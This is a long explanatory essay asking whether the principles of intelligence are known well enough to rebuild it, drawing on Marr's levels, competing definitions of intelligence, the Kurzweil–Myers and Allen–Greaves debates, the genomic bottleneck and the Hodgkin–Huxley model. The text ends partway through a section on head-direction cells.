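# Is intelligence understood well enough to be re-engineered? The scientific case for doubt

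## What would it mean to understand intelligence well enough to rebuild it?

Reverse-engineering a system means figuring out how it works by studying an existing example, and re-engineering it means building a new one from the principles learned. Some inventors, scientists and heads of technology companies believe that both can be done with intelligence, and that science already has the basic principles or soon will. Many neuroscientists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers reply that these claims go well beyond what anyone knows about brains, or about the artificial neural networks inside current AI systems.

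In this dispute, a principle is a general rule that explains how a system does what it does and that an engineer could reuse in another material. Two questions are at stake, and people often confuse them: whether anyone knows such principles for intelligence, and whether anyone needs to know them to build it.

### Brains and artificial neural networks

A neuron is a cell that gathers signals from other cells. When the signals' combined effect passes a threshold, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike or action potential, down a fibre. The spike affects other neurons at junctions called synapses, some of which make the receiving cell more likely to fire and others less likely. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes their strength. Most neuroscientists think these changes are a large part of learning.

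An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results and outputs a number based on the sum. A training program sets the weights by comparing the network's output with the desired one, calculating which small change to each weight would reduce the error, making those changes and repeating the process over many examples. A large language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and solve tasks.

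Network models only partly resemble the brain. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) point out that the successful network models in neuroscience leave out spike timing, ion channels and the branching fibres that receive a neuron's inputs. Some of these models still match recordings from single neurons surprisingly well.

### Three levels of understanding

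David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that a list of every neuron and synapse involved in seeing would not explain sight. Marr (1982), in *Vision*, argued that no one can explain how two eyes yield a sense of depth just by thinking about neurons. Researchers had already proposed networks to do this, and nearly all of them computed the wrong thing, because nobody had first stated exactly what the problem was. Columbia University's *David Marr’s Concept of a Computational Theory* compares this to bird flight, which no one can explain by studying wings alone, without a theory of how air flowing around them produces lift.

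Marr set out three levels and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register. The top level concerns what the machine computes and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, splitting them into two piles should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Multiplication would fail because a single free item would reduce the bill to zero.

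The middle level is the procedure, or algorithm, and the way the machine represents its data. A register might hold prices as ordinary decimal numerals and add them from the right, carrying a digit when a column passes nine. If it used binary numerals instead, the steps would differ. The bottom level is the hardware, which could be gears or transistors. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as the register using quite different physical materials. Marr gave a more striking example, a working computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, to play noughts and crosses by a standard method that cannot lose.

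The scheme took some years to settle. In 1976, Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* listed four "nearly independent" levels. Poggio recalled that the scheme grew out of earlier work on the fly's visual system, in which the top level was the animal's behaviour, and that Marr insisted on putting computation there instead. The change matters because a computational account explains what problem the fly is solving and why that is the right problem, which a record of its behaviour does not.

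Because the levels are only loosely connected, a person can understand one without understanding the others. A shopkeeper knows what the cash register does and why, but may have no idea how it works inside. A technician with a perfect circuit diagram who had never heard of arithmetic could trace every current without realising that the device adds. People who build neural networks often choose the training task and can read every weight, yet may not know what procedure the network uses. Whittington and Dorrell mention networks trained on clock arithmetic (where 9 plus 5 makes 2) that turned out to do the sums using Fourier analysis, the mathematics of waves. They concede that scientists don't know the brain's algorithm for natural vision and often cannot even specify the task.

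They also treat the levels as only partly independent, because hardware rules out some procedures and favours others. They argue that two biological facts, that firing rates cannot be negative and that energy is scarce, push networks towards brain-like solutions. Marr had noted that connections in a brain outnumber nerve cells by about ten thousand to one, because biological wiring can grow in three dimensions and takes few resources, whereas the wiring of conventional chips restricts the use of parallel methods. Facts about neurons can therefore be evidence about algorithms, but they do not replace an account of the algorithm.

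### From description to design

Knowledge of a machine also comes in grades, and a pendulum clock can illustrate four of them. The lowest is description, in which an observer lists the wheels and their teeth, the weight on its cord, and the metre-long steel rod with a bob at the end. The next is prediction. A householder who checks the clock against a better one for a year may learn that it loses about five seconds a day when the room is ten degrees Celsius warmer, and can use that rule without knowing why it holds.

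An explanation of how a pendulum clock works shows why it runs slow when it warms. The time of one full swing is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A steel pendulum lengthens by about twelve parts in a million for each degree of warming, and each swing takes longer by half that proportion, so a clock that is ten degrees warmer loses roughly five seconds a day. The same explanation covers the escapement, the catch that lets the wheels advance one notch at a time and gives the pendulum a small push to make up for friction.

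Design goes further still, because the designer has extracted a rule that doesn't depend on pendulums: find something that oscillates steadily, keep it going and count the cycles. A quartz watch works by the same rule, using a crystal that vibrates 32,768 times a second and a circuit that halves that frequency fifteen times to get one pulse per second.

A copyist could also make a second clock out of brass, tooth for tooth, from the description alone, and it would run. The copyist would still be no closer to being able to build the watch. For the same reason, an exact copy of a brain, if anyone could make one, would not by itself show that its maker knew the principles.

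The claim that the principles of intelligence are ready for use implies that we understand intelligence well enough to design it. Much of the evidence that gets attention shows only that we can predict or influence what a system does. Network models can predict how particular neurons will respond, well enough for researchers to create images that excite a chosen cell as strongly as possible, yet Whittington and Dorrell say of such networks that "we rarely understand the implemented algorithm".

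### What the principles would have to explain

No account of what intelligence does is as settled as the fact that a clock keeps time. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, including the psychologist E. Boring's remark that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter found no standard definition, but they thought it too pessimistic to conclude that none was possible, since many of the definitions shared features. They distilled the definitions into their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

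Psychology has several theories of intelligence but no single account of what an engineer would have to rebuild. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) describes our understanding of intelligence as "itself incomplete" and reviews Spearman's single general factor, Thurstone's seven primary abilities, and later accounts based on mental speed or working memory. Much of this work aims to explain why some people score higher than others on tests. The scores predict success at school and work, and even length of life. But a factor that explains why two people's scores differ does not show how either of them solves a problem, which an engineer would need to know.

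François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence should not be measured by achievement, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, allowing for its starting knowledge, its amount of practice and how much the new tasks differ from the old. By this definition, if two systems have the same starting knowledge and practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. In his formal scheme, a network together with its training procedure counts as an "intelligent system", while the trained network with frozen weights is only a "skill program" that the system has produced.

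A trained chess program that beats every human player shows how the two definitions differ. By Legg and Hutter's definition, it has a narrow sort of intelligence, and a program that did as well in thousands of different settings would have a great deal, however much practice it had needed. The principles of intelligence would then have to explain competence across many situations. By Chollet's definition, the chess program shows only that some intelligent process made it, and that process may have been mostly the work of its programmers. The principles would then have to explain how a child learns a usable skill from a handful of examples. Chollet thinks children do this partly by relying on inborn assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and space, which developmental psychologists call core knowledge. A complete theory of intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense could leave this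 kind of learning unexplained.

Chollet did not claim to have found the one true definition of intelligence, and other papers differ on how much of it learning efficiency captures. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) considers learning efficiency as a universal measure, and notes that people call a child gifted more for learning fast than for knowing a lot. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as questions and answers, grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" comes down to it. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) includes both a stock, the useful structure a system has acquired, and a flow, how efficiently it acquires more. It defines acquisition efficiency as I = ΔC/W, the gain in useful structure divided by the energy the system dissipates while learning. A deployed model that no longer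 learns has an acquisition efficiency of zero, but it keeps the structure it has already acquired and therefore, on this account, its intelligence.

The same problem applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine able to do most intellectual work that people can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are already AGI, because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several published definitions. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Google DeepMind's scale of levels, a test battery drawn from the psychology of human abilities, and Chollet's measure did not. An economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that machines were replacing labour. One author chose and scored the definitions, and the evidence dates from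 2024 and 2025, so the individual results may not hold for newer systems. But better systems will not change the fact that the definitions measure different things.

One response is to stop asking about intelligence. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose that evaluators of language models instead measure generality, meaning how broadly and reliably a model performs. They observe that the models that did best on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that grew out of Chollet's paper, were not consistently the ones people preferred on the LMArena benchmark. They also see no need to explain success at many tasks by a hidden quantity called intelligence, because the tasks may simply have overlapping requirements.

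Their basic measure is a model's expected score over a specified population of tasks. An average doesn't show whether a model fails on easy tasks or hard ones, so they add a second measure, generality, which is the reciprocal of the spread of the model's successes along a scale of difficulty. On its own, generality gives odd results. By their formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond it scores eight times as high as one that solves every task up to difficulty 4. Evaluators would have to report generality alongside a measure of how much the model can do, and someone must still choose the population of tasks.

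The proposal is quite useful as advice on testing, since a buyer can check a system's breadth and reliability without first settling what intelligence is. It is much less useful to an engineer, because Dhar and colleagues set aside the question of what inside a system produces its breadth, and the principles of intelligence were supposed to answer that.

### The sceptical argument

The case for doubting that anyone will soon build intelligence often has this form:

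1. Nobody knows the principles by which intelligence works, and nobody is about to find them.
2. To build intelligence, people must first know those principles.
3. So nobody will build intelligence soon.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The second half of step 1 is easy to overlook, but the argument fails without it, because we could discover next year what we don't know today.

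Step 1 can be true while step 2 is false. Chollet quotes Friedberg, an early machine learning researcher, who remarked in 1958 that if machines are ever to translate languages or do imaginative mathematics, people must either reduce those activities to an exact science and tell the machine how to proceed, or make a machine that can do them "without being told precisely how". Step 2 assumes that only the first option can work. Training a neural network is an attempt at the second. Engineers choose the goal, the data, the arrangement of units and the rule for adjusting weights, and training produces the procedure at Marr's middle level. Whether this approach can produce intelligence is an empirical question that ignorance about the brain does not settle.

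Steps 1 and 2 therefore need different kinds of evidence. Evidence for step 1 must come from neuroscience, general theories of intelligence and attempts to find out what trained networks compute. Step 2 depends on the record of engineering, including how often people have built working devices before they had a theory of them and how far trained systems have progressed. A newly discovered complication in the synapse strengthens step 1 but not step 2. If a machine were accepted by everyone as intelligent but its makers could not explain how it worked, it would refute step 2 while still supporting step 1.

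Getting everyone to accept it would be harder, because definitions of intelligence differ. Someone who follows Legg and Hutter could be satisfied by competent performance across enough different settings, but a follower of Chollet would ask how much training data that performance required. Even if step 2 is false, the forecast in step 3 may still come true for reasons unrelated to understanding, such as a shortage of money or computing power.

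## Who says the principles are known or soon will be, and on what grounds?

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on speech recognition and became famous for his forecasts, rejects step 1. In an open letter of August 2010, he said that within two decades scientists would reverse-engineer the brain well enough to understand its basic principles of operation. He argued that engineers could then apply those principles in materials much faster than nerve cells, just as aircraft designers had applied Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure in a moving fluid to its speed.

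Kurzweil had held this view since at least 2002, when he called it conservative to expect a detailed model of the human brain within twenty-five years. Econlib (2005) quoted his prediction of "a full understanding of the methods of the human brain", which he said would give AI researchers new techniques. He wrote the 2010 letter to answer PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris. Myers had seen a press report that Kurzweil expected success within one decade, and had attacked it in a blog post, *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades. He was confident because measurement and computing were improving exponentially, the brain repeats the same small circuits many times, and the genome that guides its growth is small.

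### Exponential progress

Kurzweil thinks brain research will follow the same course as the Human Genome Project, which started slowly, fell behind many people's expectations and then finished years early. A project that progresses exponentially can seem to be failing until shortly before it succeeds. If the amount of DNA that laboratories can read doubles every year, a project that has covered only 1 percent of the genome is seven doublings from the end.

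The neurologist Steven Novella accepts the genome example but doubts that it applies to the brain. In Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, he points out that the last tenth of the genome was about as hard to read as the first, whereas in some fields each gain is much harder than the one before. He supposes, for illustration, that every 1 percent of improvement is ten times harder than the previous 1 percent. Tools that double in power every year would then need about 3.3 years for each further percent, because 2 to the power 3.3 is about 10. Progress would be steady, but going from 0 to 100 percent would take more than three centuries. Novella's real-life example was speech recognition, where accuracy had become hard to improve by 2010. Neural networks have since made it far more accurate, so it is no longer a good example, though his general point still holds.

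In a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers objected that Kurzweil had no way to measure how much scientists know now, how much they need to know, or how fast they are learning it. Exponential growth makes not knowing the starting point less serious than it sounds. If knowledge of the brain doubles every year and neuroscientists now have 1 percent of what they need, they will finish in about seven years. If they have only a ten-thousandth of that, they will finish in about twenty years, only thirteen years later.

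The assumption that knowledge doubles is much harder to defend. Laboratories can count base pairs and calculations per second, but nobody has a unit for how much of the brain people understand. Faster scanners produce more data, but that supports the forecast only if there is reason to think understanding grows in proportion.

### Repeated modules

Kurzweil described the cerebellum, a region that helps with skills such as catching a ball, as one module, made of four types of neuron, repeated about ten billion times. He thought the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, had a more complicated pattern-recognising module repeated about a billion times. He said that the connections between modules also carry information, but that their pattern is highly redundant.

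Some neuroscientists find the general idea attractive. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, mentions long-standing speculation that the cortex consists of many copies of one standard circuit, and notes that the wiring of visual cortex closely resembles that of auditory cortex. Jeff Hawkins has built a theory of the cortex on a similar idea. But the human cortex has between ten and twenty billion neurons, so Kurzweil's billion modules would have only ten to twenty neurons each.

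Myers replied that the cortex's pyramidal neurons (its main type of cell, with a roughly triangular body) share a general form, but no two are alike and the differences matter. Novella also argued that the copies differ, because each has its own meaningful pattern of connections to other regions and to the body. He thought Kurzweil's description best fit the primary visual cortex, where a grid of neurons corresponds to positions in the visual field. Researchers have made the most progress with this region partly because of that layout. Nobody could explain how a pattern of connections represents a particular word, or links the word to its spelling and meaning.

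Repeated structure shortens the description of a brain, but it does less to explain what the brain computes. A memory chip has billions of identical cells, and an engineer who understands one cell knows how the chip stores data but not what program the data make up.

### The genome calculation

Kurzweil's most interesting argument starts from the information in the human genome, which he estimates at about 800 million bytes, or about 50 million after compression removes the repetition. According to the report that Myers quoted, Kurzweil assigned half of that to the brain and equated the resulting 25 million bytes with a million lines of computer code. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a brain, while Kurzweil's opponents had spoken of trillions.

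DNA has four chemical letters, so each position carries two bits. The genome's 3.1 billion or so positions therefore hold about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes, uncompressed. The compressed figure is less certain, and Kurzweil's own estimates have ranged from 12 million to 100 million bytes.

A list of the brain's connections would be enormously longer. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) gives the human brain about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. To pick out one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(86 × 10⁹), or a little over 36 bits. The list needs one such address for every synapse:

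10¹⁴ synapses × 36.3 bits ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 450 terabytes

This total is almost 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, and it doesn't include the strengths of the synapses. Zador gets nearly the same total, 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, using a round 100 billion neurons.

The gap remains under much more generous assumptions. If every neuron could connect only to its nearest million cells, an address would take 20 bits and the list would still fill 250 terabytes. *Lost in translation* considers an estimate of just one bit per synapse, which it calls implausibly low, and even that comes to about 17,000 times what the genome can hold. The small worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of which ones connect would take about 90,000 bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits so, unlike ours, it could contain a complete wiring list.

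The human genome must hold rules for growing a brain. A rule can be far shorter than what it produces. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. In *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, published by Edge well before his argument with Myers, Kurzweil estimated that the brain's connection data were a million times larger than the information in the genome. He explained the difference by processes that begin with randomness and then organise themselves.

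*Lost in translation* also concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture must vary from person to person. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the counting argument alone, because a short rule with no randomness would produce the same enormous network every time.

### Zador's genomic bottleneck

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck and thinks it helps explain how animals come to be clever. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt from the start. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs the same kind of burrow as its biological parents. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from innate wiring shaped by evolution, which also lets animals learn quickly. On this view,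 training an artificial network from scratch has to achieve what animals get from both evolution and a lifetime's learning.

Zador and three colleagues tested whether a short code could produce a network that works before it has had any training of its own, in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). A large network does a task, and a much smaller "genomic" network generates the large one. Every unit in the large network has a label of ones and zeros, loosely modelled on the molecular tags that help growing nerve fibres find their targets. The genomic network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair produces the large network.

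The researchers trained the large network briefly on its task, then trained the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights. The copy was imperfect because the genomic network was too small to memorise everything. They used the copy as the large network's new starting point and repeated the cycle, 500 times in the case of handwritten digits. They describe the goal as minimising

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

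where E₀ is the large network's error before any further training, H is the size of the genomic network G, and γ sets how heavily size counts. In practice, they chose a size and then reduced the error as far as they could.

For handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 adjustable values and reached 98 percent accuracy after ordinary training. A genomic network with 1,973 values generated a version that scored 94 percent with no further training, and one with 613 values generated a version that scored 79 percent. Guessing would score 10 percent. When the team shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the genomic network had encoded the arrangement of the weights as well as their overall spread. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, 92-fold compression gave an initial accuracy of 76 percent, compared with 89 percent after full training.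 For the video game BeamRider, initial performance remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

Whether compression finds something general is less clear. Shuvaev and colleagues hoped that a code learned from digits would help a network learn to recognise clothing, but it slightly slowed the learning. The photograph code was as helpful as the full set of photograph weights when a network learned to read house numbers, with 92 times fewer values to pass on. When the team transferred only the first layer, the network reached 50 percent accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data, against 4.8 with the uncompressed weights. In a simulation of a running cheetah, uncompressed networks often learned to make the cheetah tumble or slide on its back, while compressed ones made it run normally and adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by half. However, the main cheetah results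 used only 4.9-fold compression. On the photographs themselves, the compressed networks started from a better position but learned no faster from there.

Other researchers have extended the method. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the code specifies a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies the idea to networks with feedback loops and tests them on two memory tasks. The resulting solutions performed as well as directly trained ones and were far more compressible.

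The work of Shuvaev and colleagues makes it quite believable that a short code could carry a working innate design, although compression of a few hundred or a few thousand times is well short of the brain's 600,000. It gives less reason to expect that a short design will be easy to find. The team got their short codes by repeatedly training the large network and compressing the result, using a feedback process they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. The code is also a neural network itself, so someone could grow a digit reader from its 613 numbers and still be unable to state a rule for reading digits. However, the compressed network's features looked like the striped filters used to detect edges, while the uncompressed network's looked more like individual digits, so compression may sometimes make a network easier to interpret.

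### How much a small genome proves

Myers thought the genome argument was wrong from the start. He described the genome as a collection of molecular tools with some conditional logic, and said that the real program is the organism's development, in which cells respond to each other and to their surroundings. His examples included RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that by his estimate would take up about 12 bytes of Kurzweil's code. Biologists could not tell what RHEB does from its sequence, and had to find out by experiment how it acts on other proteins and helps control cell growth.

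In his second post, Myers added that if a seed starts a process and later interactions add information, the size of the seed doesn't limit the complexity of the result. He said that you can't learn how much information is in the operating systems and games that run on a processor by counting its transistors.

The processor comparison is weaker than it looks, because software reaches a computer from outside, as experience reaches a brain, and Kurzweil's limit applied only to the brain before it interacts with its environment. Molecules in an embryo follow the laws of chemistry, and what they build depends on the genome, the contents of the egg, the surroundings and chance. If the egg and the surroundings stay the same, the genome's length limits how much design the embryo can inherit. Chance also adds information, since nobody could predict every branch of a neuron from DNA, but a random detail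 that differs between two equally capable people cannot be part of the design they share.

Novella's objection is better. He says no brain exists before it interacts with the environment, because the brain organises itself in response to use. The visual cortex needs visual input to develop properly, depth perception needs both eyes to work together, and language needs exposure to language. An engineer with the complete innate design would therefore still have to supply suitable experience, which narrows what Kurzweil's limit covers but does not remove the limit.

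The limit does not show that a million lines of code would be enough, however, because the genome is a short description only for a living cell, which can read it. If the shortest genetic description of the design has length L, a computer program that produces the same design need be no longer than L + c, where c is the length of a program that simulates the cell and its surroundings. Kurzweil's estimate leaves out c. There may be a shortcut that captures what matters about the brain without simulating any chemistry, but someone has to find it, and the size of the genome doesn't indicate how long that will take.

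A short piece of information can be extremely hard to find. A standard 16-byte encryption key is about three million times shorter than Kurzweil's compressed genome, yet nobody can find a well-chosen one by trying the possibilities. Evolution found the rules for wiring brains, but Zador notes that it acted on countless quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years. *Complex computation from developmental priors* calls it a "mystery" how development turns a genome into specific, useful circuits.

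Genome size is also not a good measure of how complicated a brain is. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than forty times larger than ours. The calculation gives an upper limit on one part of the problem, and it is a good answer to the claim that the innate design must fill trillions of lines of code.

Myers's remaining complaint was that Kurzweil named no method. Kurzweil said that he did not propose to reverse-engineer the brain from the genome and had used the genome only to argue about complexity. This did not satisfy Myers, because it left the method unspecified. He expected progress to come from physiology, molecular biology, genetics and development together, and foresaw "a long hard slog" in all of them. This is probably his most damaging point against a forecast with a date on it. Novella also noticed that "basic" principles are so vague that Kurzweil could claim success at almost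 any time, and that one could argue neuroscientists already understood the brain's basic functions.

### Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. The singularity is the point at which, according to Kurzweil and others, machines will become so much cleverer than people that nobody can foresee what follows. Kurzweil expected it by 2045. Allen had set up an institute to map the brain, so he had no objection to the research itself.

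Allen and Greaves argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because it would also need software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) lists the three ways they considered for producing that software: gaining a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought each was unlikely to succeed by 2045.

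Allen and Greaves said that scientific understanding advances in irregular bursts, unlike computing power, which accelerates smoothly, and that new findings sometimes force researchers to reconsider what they thought they had settled. They also described a "complexity brake" on this progress. According to their essay, excerpted on the web page *Existential risk from AI*, people need "more and more specialized knowledge" to describe a natural system as they go deeper into it, and their theories grow more complicated. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that the human brain's structure gets harder to understand as we learn more, because closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons.

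Duplicating a brain was supposed to avoid this difficulty. The neuroscientist Henry Markram was then saying that the whole human brain could be simulated within ten years. Allen and Greaves replied that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not let a programmer simulate its flight, because the programmer would also need to know how the parts work together. Likewise, a good brain scan would leave out much of what a modeller needs to know about how neurons behave.

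Allen and Greaves said that AI research, which tries to build the software from scratch, was far from succeeding and was not improving exponentially, and that the complexity brake applied to it too. They believed that nobody could write the software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, which is step 2 of the sceptical argument. If building from scratch requires the same understanding as the scientific approach, it is hardly a separate way to get the software. If it doesn't, the brake on neuroscience is weak evidence of how fast AI will progress.

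The writer Lincoln Cannon almost immediately challenged the premise that people must understand a system before they can model it. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) argued that people can use scanning technology to model and simulate systems they do not understand. He chose the right premise to attack, but his argument depends on scans good enough to capture whatever matters in a brain, and Allen and Greaves doubted that scans alone could do it.

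Christof Koch, chief scientist at Allen's institute, estimated how hard the brain is to understand. Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* explains that he used Bell numbers, which count the ways to divide a set into groups. Three objects can be grouped in 5 ways, and ten objects in 115,975. Koch applied the formula to a patch of visual cortex with two million neurons. He calculated that working through all the possible interactions would take on the order of 10 million years, even with steady improvement in technology of the kind Moore's law describes for computer chips.

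Nobody would study a brain by testing every possible grouping of its neurons, just as an electronics engineer doesn't test every possible grouping of the transistors in a radio. Koch himself suggested that modules might make the project feasible, since researchers who could treat a group of neurons as one unit would only need to work out how the units affect each other. The calculation shows that exhaustive study is hopeless and that progress depends on finding the right units, though nobody was sure what those were.

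Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil Responds*, complaining that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil had written that 2005 book to deal with such criticisms, including the claims that software was "stuck in the mud" and that the brain was too complicated. Against the complexity brake, he argued that people can reproduce what an organ does without reproducing all its details. To build an artificial pancreas, for example, a designer needs to understand how one insulin-producing cell behaves, simplify that behaviour and apply it to a large group of cells, but does not need to model every structure inside every cell.

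The pancreas example shows that growing biological detail doesn't always hold engineers back, because the part they need can stay simple for decades. But doctors already knew that the insulin-producing cells help to control blood sugar, so the designers of an artificial pancreas knew from the start what their device had to compute, which is the top level in Marr's scheme. Nobody has a comparably clear statement of what most of the cortex computes, and without one it is hard to know which details are safe to ignore.

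AI Impacts found Allen and Greaves's argument inconclusive. Their claims were qualitative, and researchers could still meet a particular date even if progress is slow and there is a long way to go. Other people with at least as much expertise disagreed with them. AI Impacts wanted comparable measures of achievement and speed in both brain science and AI. Myers had asked Kurzweil for the same thing, and neither side had more than a few such measures.

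### OpenAI's claim to know how to build AGI

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made what sounds like a stronger claim in January 2025, when he wrote on his blog that the company was confident that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". According to TIME, OpenAI has traditionally defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that does better than humans at most economically valuable work.

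That definition covers what a system can do, but not how it does it. Altman was claiming that OpenAI would reach AGI if it kept training and improving its models by methods it already had or could foresee. Such methods can work reliably even if nobody can explain why, just as bakers made good bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. Kurzweil expected scientists to extract principles from the brain and hand them to engineers, but Altman's claim could be true even if nobody ever worked out how the brain or the finished machine produces its answers.

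Proof that nobody understands the cortex would undermine Kurzweil's claim but not Altman's, which is about how to build AGI. Altman's claim can be tested by whether his method produces AGI, and he announced his confidence before it had. The AI commentator Gary Marcus disagreed that AGI was "basically a solved problem". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said the uncertainty about reaching AGI on existing hardware was too great for such categorical statements, and mentioned the difficulties of robotics.

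Altman also hedged, telling Bloomberg at about the same time that AGI had become "a very sloppy term" and that someone would probably develop it during Donald Trump's term. Two weeks after the blog post, some of OpenAI's followers had concluded from employees' hints that the company had already developed AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman asked them to lower their expectations a hundredfold.

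OpenAI has never claimed the kind of understanding that Kurzweil predicted, and some of its statements suggest that it lacks it. According to TIME, the company has written that it does not know how to reliably steer and control AI systems more capable than humans. People who understood the principles of such a system would not necessarily be able to control it, but they would have some idea of why it behaved as it did and what they would have to change.

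## What has neuroscience established about how brains work?

Neuroscientists can explain thoroughly how some parts of the nervous system work. They know how a nerve fibre carries an impulse and how a fly keeps track of which way it is facing, and they have a powerful but disputed theory of how animals learn from rewards. They have no comparable explanation of how a person understands a sentence.

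### How a nerve fibre carries an impulse

The inside of a resting neuron is several hundredths of a volt negative compared with the fluid around it. Sodium ions (electrically charged atoms) are more concentrated outside the cell, and potassium ions are more concentrated inside. In 1939 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley slid a fine electrode into the giant nerve fibre of a squid and found that the voltage rose past zero during an impulse. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* gives the overshoot as 40 to 50 millivolts. Physiologists had thought that an impulse only brought the voltage to zero, which could not explain the overshoot.

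After the Second World War, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used a voltage clamp, a feedback circuit that holds the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane at a chosen value and measures the current needed to keep it there. They found that a rise in voltage lets sodium in, which raises the voltage further and so lets in more sodium. The sodium route soon closes and potassium flows out, which brings the voltage back down.

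Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, wrote the current through a patch of membrane as

I = C dV/dt + gₖn⁴(V − Vₖ) + gₙₐm³h(V − Vₙₐ) + gₗ(V − Vₗ)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which has capacitance C. The others are the currents carried by potassium, sodium and a small leak. Each g is the greatest ease with which that current can flow, and each V with a subscript is the voltage at which it stops. The quantities n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and show how far the routes are open. Each changes by a rule of the form

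dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

where α and β depend only on the voltage. The fourth power reproduces the slow start of the potassium current, as if four particles all had to be in place before an ion could cross. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but Hodgkin and Huxley did not think the improvement was worth the complication.

Hodgkin and Huxley took all their constants from voltage-clamped membranes and then calculated how an unclamped nerve would behave. To find the speed of an impulse, they guessed a value and solved the equations step by step. If the voltage ran off towards plus or minus infinity, they guessed again, until they found a speed at which it returned to rest. The result was 18.8 metres per second, about 11 percent below the 21.2 they had measured in the same fibre, and they had not adjusted anything to fit. The equations also gave roughly the right threshold and accounted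 for the short period after an impulse when a nerve will not fire again.

Hodgkin and Huxley thought they had established only that fairly simple changes in permeability were enough to explain the impulse. They said that equations of a very different form would probably have done as well, and that the success of theirs was no evidence for the particles. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that none of their papers mentioned ion channels, the proteins that let the ions through. According to *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective*, Neher and Sakmann confirmed that channels existed in 1976, and MacKinnon's group crystallised a potassium channel in 1998. Potassium channels turned out to have four similar parts around a central pore, which fits the fourth power in Hodgkin and Huxley's equations. The electrical account is one of the most successful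 theories in biology, though *Spark or Sound* describes a remaining debate about the physical nature of the impulse.

It is a theory of Marr's bottom level. Squid, flies and people all use much the same kind of impulse, so the impulse alone cannot explain why only people can do algebra.

### How a fly knows which way it is facing

Some neurons in a rat's brain fire only when its head points in a particular direction, and they go on doing so in the dark. In the 1990s theorists proposed that such cells act as if they were arranged in a ring, with each cell standing for one direction. Cells for similar directions excite each other and cells for different directions inhibit each other. In one version, the strength of the connection between cells j and k is

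W = Jᵢ + Jₑ cos(θⱼ − θₖ)

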